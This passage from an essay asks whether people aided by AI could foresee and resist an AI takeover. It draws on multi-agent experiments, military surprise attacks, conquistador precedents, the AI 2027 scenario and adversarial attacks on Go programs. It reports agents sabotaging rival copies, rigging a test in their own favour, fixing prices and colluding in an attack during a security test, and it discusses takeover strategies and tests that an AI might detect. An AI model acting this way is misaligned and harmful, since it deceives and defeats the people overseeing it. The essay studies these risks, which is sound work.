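A month after the Fermat proof, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the indivisible parts from which all finite groups are built, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof takes up some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians.

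Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and obtained 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years. People had a larger part in this than in the Fermat run. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the staff gave the agents an initial blueprint of the whole argument.

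The published proof needed repairs. Most of the faults were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where its version had to depart from the literature. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team had to take another route. A few dozen agents working with Axiom's staff found these faults in under a month. The hundred specialists who had built the proof over decades had missed them, as had their readers.

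Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick had also been working on parts of the same proof since January. They used AI to formalise four major theorems on the way to the classification, writing nearly a million lines in just over six months. China Science Daily reports that their system ran independent tasks in parallel but made any change that could affect the whole project one at a time, to avoid conflicts. This made the work 4.2 times faster than doing everything in sequence. If just under a quarter of a job cannot be divided, even an unlimited number of workers would achieve only the same gain.

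One of the four theorems rested on 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependence among them had 458 links. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one agent (30,298/458). In early September, a member of the team said that a complete check of the classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced one on October 26.

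### Agents that got in each other's way

Both projects succeeded in a setting that people had designed to keep agents coordinated. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described what happened when agents had much less structure.

In one experiment, researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were all bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from a chief executive. In groups of 80, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, because the changes conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Larger groups got a smaller share of their changes accepted. With two newer models, the agents avoided these conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the latest model tested, both shared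 code and got most of its changes accepted.

Anthropic suggests that agents coordinate so differently from people partly because explaining a task takes an agent about as much effort as doing it. For people, talking takes little effort compared with doing the work, so a human team may spend a long time in meetings.

Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. The researchers gave four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the strongest model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models were right only 17–36% of the time. Human committees make the same mistake, discussing what everyone already knows.

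Agents did better at finding security flaws, since they can search different places without waiting for each other. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group's advantage was variety, as its members built their own tools and specialised. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

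### Shared blind spots

A thousand copies of one model have much more similar habits than a thousand people hired by a company, even when nobody has told the copies what to do. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. When agents in separate runs were asked to write fiction on any subject, several gave their stories the same title.

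This can be harmless, or it can wreck a whole system. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a computer with limited capacity. They all decided to keep asking, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the computer accepted 117 jobs. In a human office, one person might behave like that, but the others would complain.

A single weakness could therefore work against every copy. People once found such a weakness in a superhuman Go program. The Fermat run shows that copies can catch some of each other's errors, at least if they work from different material and check by computing. But Lean, a proof checker that doesn't share Claude's habits, also checked their work. Without an outside check like that, a second copy's approval may add little evidence that the first copy was right.

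If most companies and governments rented the same few AI models to defend themselves, one deception might fool all their systems at once. The balance of power Karnofsky imagines would also be weaker than it looked, because the AIs on both sides could be copies of each other.

### Whether copies would share aims

Copies of one AI presumably have the same values, since they have the same training, but whether they would be loyal to each other depends on what those values are. If every copy wants a certain theorem proved, one proof satisfies them all. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, they become rivals when there isn't enough hardware for all of them.

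Different instructions can also set copies against each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own work as somebody else's. With two older models, most runs either ended with one copy winning by force or never settled.

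The strongest model, Mythos 5, behaved differently. Its agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, although they sometimes locked the others out first. In several runs, they agreed to a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set them.

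This partly supports Karnofsky. People had given the agents conflicting orders, and the agents resolved the conflict by making a bargain among themselves that set some of those orders aside. But in many of the successful runs they asked for human help, which conspirators would not do. Thinking alike also didn't make the copies cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them lose if everyone does it. They settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

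Agents have cooperated where nobody wanted them to. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents each supposed to maximise their own profit began fixing prices almost at once when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated an attack on another company during a security test. Some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing it. No evidence has emerged that any of them tried to report or stop the attack.

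Anderson concludes that copies don't need a lasting secret goal to turn on people together. If something in a situation leads one copy to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to do the same, so a large group could change its behaviour suddenly. He suggests monitoring AI agents with models from a different family. The evidence is still limited because OpenAI had switched off its usual monitoring for the test and weakened the models' refusals. The agents that found the others' messages may also have already been looking for ways to cheat.

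Anderson also expects such groups to have more ambitious aims than single agents. An agent needs help with a large aim, so it has a reason to recruit others, but it can usually achieve a modest aim alone. In the OpenAI case, though, the agents first sought each other out because they were stuck, and all they wanted throughout was the answers to their test.

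## Plans that succeed although the other side sees them

Most of the major wars between 1939 and 1980 began with a surprise attack, and in most cases the victim already had substantial evidence that it was coming. Surprise attacks between states often work even though the planners on both sides are human and can understand each other's ideas, so being able to understand an enemy's plan is not enough protection against it.

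In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts blames the success of surprise attacks on the disbelief of political leaders rather than on a lack of warnings from their intelligence services. Stalin had plenty of warning that Germany would attack in June 1941, but he believed he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke it.

Disbelief is one reason defenders fail to stop a plan they can see, but there are others. The attacker's intention may stay unclear until late, or the defenders may disagree about it. Each step may look too small to be worth resisting. Sometimes the defenders understand the whole plan and still have no good way to respond.

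### When the intention is unclear

More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israeli officials obtained its battle plan. Bergman and Goldman report in *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago* that the plan was about 40 pages long and that Hamas followed it closely, killing about 1,200 people. Israeli military and intelligence leaders had read it and decided such an attack was beyond Hamas's abilities. Officers responsible for the Gaza border wrote that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had adopted the plan. In July 2023 an experienced analyst warned that Hamas had just rehearsed something similar, and a colonel dismissed her concerns.

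Officials privately concede that Israel could have blunted the attack, or even prevented it, by taking these warnings seriously. Israel had the plan but didn't believe that Hamas could or would carry it out.

An army preparing to invade looks much like one that is holding an exercise or bluffing. If one build-up in ten leads to an attack, a defender who mobilises every time will see no attack nine times out of ten, even if mobilising is the right policy. Israel raised its alert in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that didn't come, and was slow to mobilise before the real one in October. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses that war and Pearl Harbor to argue that governments should not plan on receiving a warning that leaves no doubt.

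An AI's early moves could be hard to interpret. A request for more computers would look the same whether the AI planned to use them for its owner's work or for a later fight. Even the warning signs Karnofsky expects, such as AIs caught stealing, could look like ordinary software faults.

### When the defenders disagree

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain told their allies that they expected an invasion. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprinted Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that most of NATO's intelligence chiefs were sceptical when the US director of national intelligence presented the evidence to them in November 2021. Some feared that a strong response would provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent. French and German agencies thought Russia was bluffing to pressure Ukraine. "We had all the same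 information about the troops at the border," said Etienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador to Ukraine, but the allies disagreed about what Putin was thinking.

The sceptics had sensible reasons for doubt. They remembered the false intelligence that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Americans were again hiding the sources of their most sensitive evidence. They also thought the Russian force was too small. Moscow expected a tenth of Ukrainians, or four million people, to resist. In Kyiv, President Zelenskiy worried that public talk of war would cause a panic and bring down the country without a shot being fired.

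The sceptics correctly judged that the plan was bad, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not try it. Washington made the opposite mistake. It predicted the invasion but expected a quick Russian victory, so when Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, it refused. He later compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine.

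*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) separates a warning's accuracy from how well it reaches decision-makers and how willing they are to act on it. A warning can succeed in one respect and fail in another. In 2022 the analysts were right about the invasion of Ukraine, but most of the time available to respond was spent persuading others.

The same case gives defenders some hope, because Ukraine kept its capital despite being badly prepared. Germany and Japan both achieved surprise in 1941 but lost the war. Surprise can win the opening of a conflict, but the victim suffers strategic defeat only if it cannot recover, and large countries often can.

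### When each step is too small to resist

An attacker can also take something limited and leave the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. Strategists call this a fait accompli. Russia did it in 2014 when it occupied and annexed Crimea without first demanding that Ukraine hand it over. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that persuaded a state to give up land.

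These are counts of successes, so they don't show how likely any one attempt is to work or how many victims saw the seizure coming. Altman has since studied 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for a book, *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become rarer since the Second World War, but small seizures by states hoping to avoid war have persisted.

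An attacker who repeats small seizures is using salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) finds that they appeal most to expanding states when retaliation would be damaging and the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains. It also helps if the attacker can calm fears of further seizures. The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi gave the method its name in the 1940s, when he boasted of slicing away his rivals' parties like salami. The economist Thomas Schelling later illustrated it with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little, and the parent never gets an obvious moment to object.

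Suppose an attacker plans ten steps. At each step, the defender loses 3 units by giving way and 5 by resisting, so giving way always looks better. A defender who reasons like this ten times loses 30 units.

A defender who sees the whole plan may still be right to give in at every step. Suppose the plan has ten steps, each of which takes 3 from the defender, and resisting a step means losing 5. If resistance stops only one step at a time, resisting all ten loses 50, while giving in loses 30. But if resisting once ends the whole series, a defender who resists the first step loses only 5. Even at the ninth step, the defender would do better to resist, losing 5 instead of the 6 that the last two steps would take.

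Resisting may also bring greater losses as the attacker gains strength. The last column of this table assumes that these losses start at 5 and rise by 3 with each step.

| When the defender resists | Total loss if resisting always costs 5 | Total loss if the cost rises |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 5 | 17 | 29 |
| Step 6 | 20 | 35 |
| Step 9 | 29 | 53 |
| Never | 30 | 30 |

If the loss from resisting grows as the plan proceeds, a defender who first recognises the pattern at step six is too late, because resisting would then mean losing 20 to save 15.

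Understanding the plan early helps the defender a great deal here, even if the defender isn't sure about it. Suppose that after the first step the attacker will either stop or go on to take all ten, and that p is the chance of going on. A defender who gives way then loses 3 + 27p on average. This is more than the 5 lost by resisting whenever p is above 2/27, or about 7%, so a defender who sees even a one in ten chance of a long series should resist at once.

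A group of defenders has a harder problem. If ten allies share the losses equally, each loses 0.3 per step and 3 in total, so no ally would give up 5 to stop the attacker alone, even if it knew the whole plan. They would all gain by giving up 0.5 each, but they would have to agree to do so while the attacker was telling each of them that it would take no further steps.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin through a series of moves, each with an innocent explanation. A Soviet division arrives to calm a border clash. Then the road to the city closes, supposedly as an exercise of sovereignty, and the East Germans offer to supply the hungry inhabitants while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. The Western allies' well-known answer to this problem during the Cold War was to keep troops in the city as a tripwire. The troops were too few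 to hold the city, but an attacker would have had to fight them, which would have turned a small step into a large one, and their deaths would have made a larger response hard to avoid.

In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman says tripwires are often the best tool against such seizures, though he warns that placing them can itself be a provocation. He thinks a clear public declaration is much less effective. People could set a similar tripwire for AI by agreeing in advance to shut down any system that copies itself without permission, however harmless the copy looks. They would have to detect the copying and keep their word even when the system was earning its owner a lot of money.

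### When understanding is what defeats you

Some plans work only if the other side understands them. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale should accept $16,000.

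The buyer only has to tell the seller the truth about the bet. A seller who didn't understand it might hold out for $19,000, and the buyer would lose the house. Schelling points out that a threat of mutual destruction is also useless against an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. Deutsch's universal explainers would be ideal targets for such a threat because they can understand any explanation.

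The seller has two ways out. He can commit himself first by betting that he will not sell for less than $19,000, or he can find the third person and pay to have the buyer's bet cancelled. Both require him to act quickly, and understanding the bet better would not help him.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy that might have advanced in the hope that the army would run now has to decide whether to fight troops who cannot retreat. When both sides want to avoid a clash, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid it.

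An AI might be unusually good at committing itself to a plan if it could prove what it was going to do, for instance by showing people its code or handing a decision to a program it could no longer change. But people can commit themselves too. If a power station automatically cut power to a data centre whenever certain alarms went off, the AI inside would have the last chance to avoid a clash. An AI also needs something to threaten with, so a weak one would gain little from these tactics.

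### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI that began with few resources would have to beat a much larger opponent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, looked for historical cases of small forces doing this in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was responding to the view that nobody can take over the world without being more powerful than everyone else combined.

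Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by taking its most important ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo's post is generous in treating the plan as complete by 1513. Portugal held ports and sea routes but didn't conquer the large inland states.

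Kokotajlo credits the three men's success mostly to better technology and strategy, but historians give much more weight to other causes. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories largely to disease and divisions among the native peoples, with steel weapons as a further advantage. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor as Aztec emperor and much of the population. The Incas had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

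Local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figure, they made up 98% of Cortés's army. The people of Tlaxcala had long been at war with the Aztecs and saw the Spaniards as useful helpers. Much of the story of a tiny band beating an empire comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner notes in a student paper, *The Aztec Empire*, that their accounts belittled the native population to justify the conquest.

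Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also counts recruiting local people as part of how the conquerors won. Before reading further, he wrote in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he expected disease to have mattered in Peru mainly by killing soldiers and starting the civil war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

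Three successes are weak evidence about the odds, because many expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The Aztecs and Incas also knew nothing about Europe, whereas people build AI systems and study them every day. Kokotajlo himself wrote that the cases prove nothing about AI.

A small force doesn't have to be stronger than a whole society if part of that society will fight on its side. Tlaxcala's leaders understood their bargain with Cortés and had good reasons to make it, but the alliance helped put all of Mexico under Spanish rule. Companies or governments that use an AI against their rivals could make the same mistake.

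### Takeover stories made of ordinary steps

Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind, so a divided committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its aims. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and the government gives it more and more control over factories and weapons to keep up with China. China's own AI secretly makes a deal with the successor. When the AIs turn on people in 2030, nobody can resist.

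Readers can follow almost every step of the scenario, and so could the characters. They still fail because the evidence is unclear, they disagree with each other, and they gradually hand over all control. In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down and people keep control.

The scenario is meant as a serious but very uncertain prediction. It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war, and several of its writers expected slower progress than it describes.

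In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it and acquires money and computers. Sable works through people who mostly don't know whom they are helping, then causes a disaster that makes humanity depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real takeover to go differently. They argue that a real superintelligence would also use methods that nobody today foresees, much as an Aztec soldier who saw the first Spanish ship could not have foreseen guns.

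A method that nobody foresees may still be easy to understand afterwards. An Aztec soldier could have learned how a gun works, so this view is compatible with Deutsch's. But this view is hard to test, because critics cannot look for errors in a method that nobody has described. They can look for errors in the ordinary steps, so those steps are the more useful part of both stories.

One weakness of such stories is that a long chain of events is usually unlikely to happen in full. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, all ten will work only about 11% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI could choose among many plans and change course when something went wrong. That helps less if every plan depends on the same weak step, such as going unnoticed while the AI is still easy to switch off.

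Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that it hardly argues for the sudden leap in ability that Sable's success depends on. If AI improved more gradually, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems first. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related objection to *AI 2027*. In its bad ending, the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He expects the same technology to improve medicine, computer security and people's ability to spot manipulation. In the story, however, people cannot use the best AIs to defend themselves, because those AIs are either the attacker or its partner.

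## Whether people aided by AI could understand in time

The characters in *AI 2027* lose partly because no strong AI in the story is on their side. People with such an AI could ask it to help them spot an opponent's moves, understand them and choose a response. They wouldn't have to discover the opponent's ideas themselves, only follow an explanation of them, which Deutsch says any person can do.

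### Borrowed speed

Deutsch gives the most general version of this reply in his interview with Patel. He argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to make their own thinking equally fast.

Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain so easily, and any delay would add to the problem. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, and doctors learn to speed up brains to match it one year later, the AI will already have had a century of thinking time. If the upgrade is only partial, and a tenth of someone's thinking still has to pass through ordinary neurons, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of ten, however fast the added device is.

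Learning takes time even when nothing in the brain prevents it. Deutsch gives the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will probably never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch adds that some of his relatives had to migrate and very quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. A threat from an AI might motivate people similarly, but even learning a language quickly takes months.

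Nobody can yet speed up a human brain, so for now people can use a machine's speed only by having a separate machine do some of the thinking and give them the results.

### Barak and Edelman's case

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that this arrangement would be good enough. They accept that AI will far outperform today's people in many fields, and assume for the sake of argument that some AI will be able to plan over years. But its opponents, they argue, would be people with AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

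They distinguish AI systems by how far ahead their goals lie. A short-term system produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a list of shares to buy for next week. A long-term system pursues a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has run its course, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. They think people would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and, in several key fields, *only* AIs with long-term goals were powerful. If short-term systems were just as useful, people could use them to match the long-term planner.

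#### Foresight

Barak and Edelman's main premise is that intelligence improves long forecasts less than short ones. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but for a day next year neither does better than the seasonal average. Wars and markets involve many people who are hard to predict, so elaborate plans of move and countermove soon fail. They support this premise with test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, the chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the main skill in long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

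Weather forecasting has since improved in a way that fits their view. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast model beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures its developers checked, but its forecasts still covered only 15 days. The Swedish figures are weaker evidence. In the same table, the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Differences between people also can't show how well a mind a thousand times faster would lead.

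More seriously, an attacker may not need much foresight. The intruder at the power company looked a few hours ahead at most, and a fast attacker can respond to surprises instead of predicting them. Salami tactics can also work one step at a time. A reader of the essay added that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

#### Training and goals

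Barak and Edelman also expected long-term planning to be hard to train. An AI rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely be rewarded if any step can ruin the attempt. With a 5% chance of failure at each step, about 60% of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. They therefore expected developers to build powerful systems by training them on short tasks.

AI agents have since managed much longer projects, including the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That project consisted of thousands of small tasks that Lean could check immediately, so it fits the prediction about training. But it also shows that agents with a good way to divide the work can complete a long project through many short tasks. This makes it harder to distinguish a tool with only short-term abilities from a long-term planner.

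They argue that a system trained on short tasks would not develop long-term goals unless those goals were somehow linked to its training. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one word at a time. It could have made its later predictions easier by repeating "blah" until the next "blah" became certain, but it didn't, because training had never rewarded it for its total accuracy over a whole text.

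That is some comfort, but AIs with short-term goals can cause trouble too. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in 2026 were only trying to get the answers to their test. Barak and Edelman don't claim that short-term systems are harmless, and they acknowledge in a footnote that training for short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones. Defenders aided by AI would also need that AI to do what they asked, which is a stronger requirement than lacking long-term goals.

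Another claim is that an AI whose ability depends mainly on computing power cannot improve itself without limit just by rewriting its code. This would slow an AI that had to obtain more chips, but one that already had a large supply could still be far ahead. A further claim is that people may be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system and use them safely. The chess engine Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and went on to beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. This example is limited, though, because a chess program has no plans outside the game that could threaten the people borrowing from it.

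#### Explanations

The last premise is that checking an idea takes less work than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but students now learn it even though their brains are no better than the ancient Greeks'. So Barak and Edelman expect an AI adviser to be able to justify its advice in terms people can follow. It might recommend selling a product at a loss because this would increase the firm's market share. But if an AI chief executive could justify its strategy only with an enormous tree of possible moves and replies, the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think boards would refuse, and would lose little by refusing.

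Mathematicians quickly understood Claude's work on the invariant subspace problem, which supports the first half of this claim. The second half assumes that the best strategies in real life have short explanations. Some of the best strategies in chess don't, and Barak and Edelman themselves give a queen sacrifice as an example. They believe the world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work, but no experiment has tested this against an AI much better at planning than people. Even a short explanation can take a long time to absorb. Students need years to learn quantum mechanics, even with teachers who want them to succeed.

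### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) applies the same idea to a fight for survival. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with air filters and sensors.

Buterin's answer to manipulation is a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and acts in that person's interests. Someone facing a brilliant persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less brilliant. Early versions exist, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours. Equipping everybody might take too long, so Buterin suggests that politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies could get these AIs first.

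He says defence can work only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the leading AI can't break into all their defences at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He says defence becomes unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead, so he worries about plans to build a single dominant AI, even a well-meaning one. If that AI went wrong, nobody could resist it.

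Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers him on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo points out that in the scenario's bad ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal analyst cannot exist. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to defend against. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the front and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects making it trustworthy to delay that company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another participant, is less worried about a six-month gap, because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

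Abram Demski argued in the same discussion that if all the best AIs were secretly allied, people would be asking the attackers to design the defences. The AIs could leave out the defence that would stop them, or build it badly. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences separately and treating a glaring omission from the AIs' list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that experts would disagree too much about the right list for an omission to prove anything.

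The same problem divided NATO's intelligence chiefs in 2021, but here the AI under suspicion would also be writing some of the intelligence reports. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative. They are strongest if several AIs of similar strength exist and at least one really works for people, and much weaker if either condition fails.

### Correspondence chess

Chess players with engines to help them almost never lose. In correspondence chess, players may use any engine or database and usually have days to think about each move. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws. The organisers of the tournament he was announcing planned to test a new scoring system that separates players by the material they have left when they agree to a draw.

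In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with just two more wins than losses. One of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner finished the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses.

Until recently, people could still improve on the engines' moves. In one game, a published book recommended castling, and the engines of the time did too, because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that after castling the defender could block the position and draw. He moved a rook instead, aiming for a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He thinks newer engines have fixed most such weaknesses. In the world final he spent 37 moves persuading an opponent to push one pawn, then found that the rest of his plan would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count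 as a draw.

These results are good news for aided defenders, because they show that an opponent with the best available AI can fail to beat somebody who has it too. But they depend on favourable conditions:

- Both players have equal tools. Anyone can get the leading engines, and a player who had only a much older one would probably lose.
- Both have ample time, so a player can compare several engines' analyses before answering.
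- The game starts from a position that nearly all experts believe is a draw. An engine cannot save Black in the Lucena position, which is lost however well Black plays.
- The helpers are loyal. Stockfish gives both players the same analysis and has no interest in who wins. If your opponent had secretly altered your copy to misjudge one kind of position, you might lose without ever learning why.

The draws also don't show that the players understand the moves, because somebody who always copied the engine's first choice would probably draw nearly every game too.

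### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go is a better example than chess of people learning from a machine and then winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how that copy would respond in any position.

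The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo wasn't searching ahead much, and the researchers stopped it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then repeated the search and found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

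The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions for every move. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It plays so badly in general that amateurs can beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from records of these games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally let a human professional beat any opponent. Go players had used KataGo for years without discovering this weakness, but after a machine search found it, a person understood it well enough to win.

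This supports the case for aided defenders better than the chess draws do, because Pelrine had to understand the idea. But KataGo was in some ways an easy target, because it didn't learn from its defeats and the attackers could practise on an exact copy. People who build an AI also have copies of it, so they could search for its weaknesses in the same way before any conflict. However, an AI that recognised these tests might behave differently in them, which KataGo could not do.

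KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of it to the program's training. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attacks against each repaired program while letting that program examine 65,536 positions per move.

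| Repair | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|
| More training on examples of the weakness | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

All these attacks were variations on capturing a ring. People can easily see how to defend against each, and a human expert could carry out several of them by hand. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, but a determined attacker could still find one that worked.

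Defenders aided by AI could be on either side of such a contest. If they search for weaknesses in a hostile AI, they are in Pelrine's position. If they rely on an AI helper, their opponent can search for weaknesses in the helper, and they may, like KataGo, expect to win until one move before they lose.

People have also become better at beating KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to win an official game against it, with a head start of two stones, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). The game lasted nearly five hours. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that he won the deciding game of the series two days later, making the score 2–1. Shin had no engine to consult while he played, but top professionals now do much of their training with AI, so they already understand some of its ideas when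 there is no time to consult it.

### How well people and AI work together

A person who checks an AI's answers may catch some of its mistakes and so do better than the AI alone, as people once did in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used engines. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines consistently, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared. They presume that the person would no longer add anything.

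*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better alone, while adding people worsened them by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

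Two tasks from a single experiment show the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

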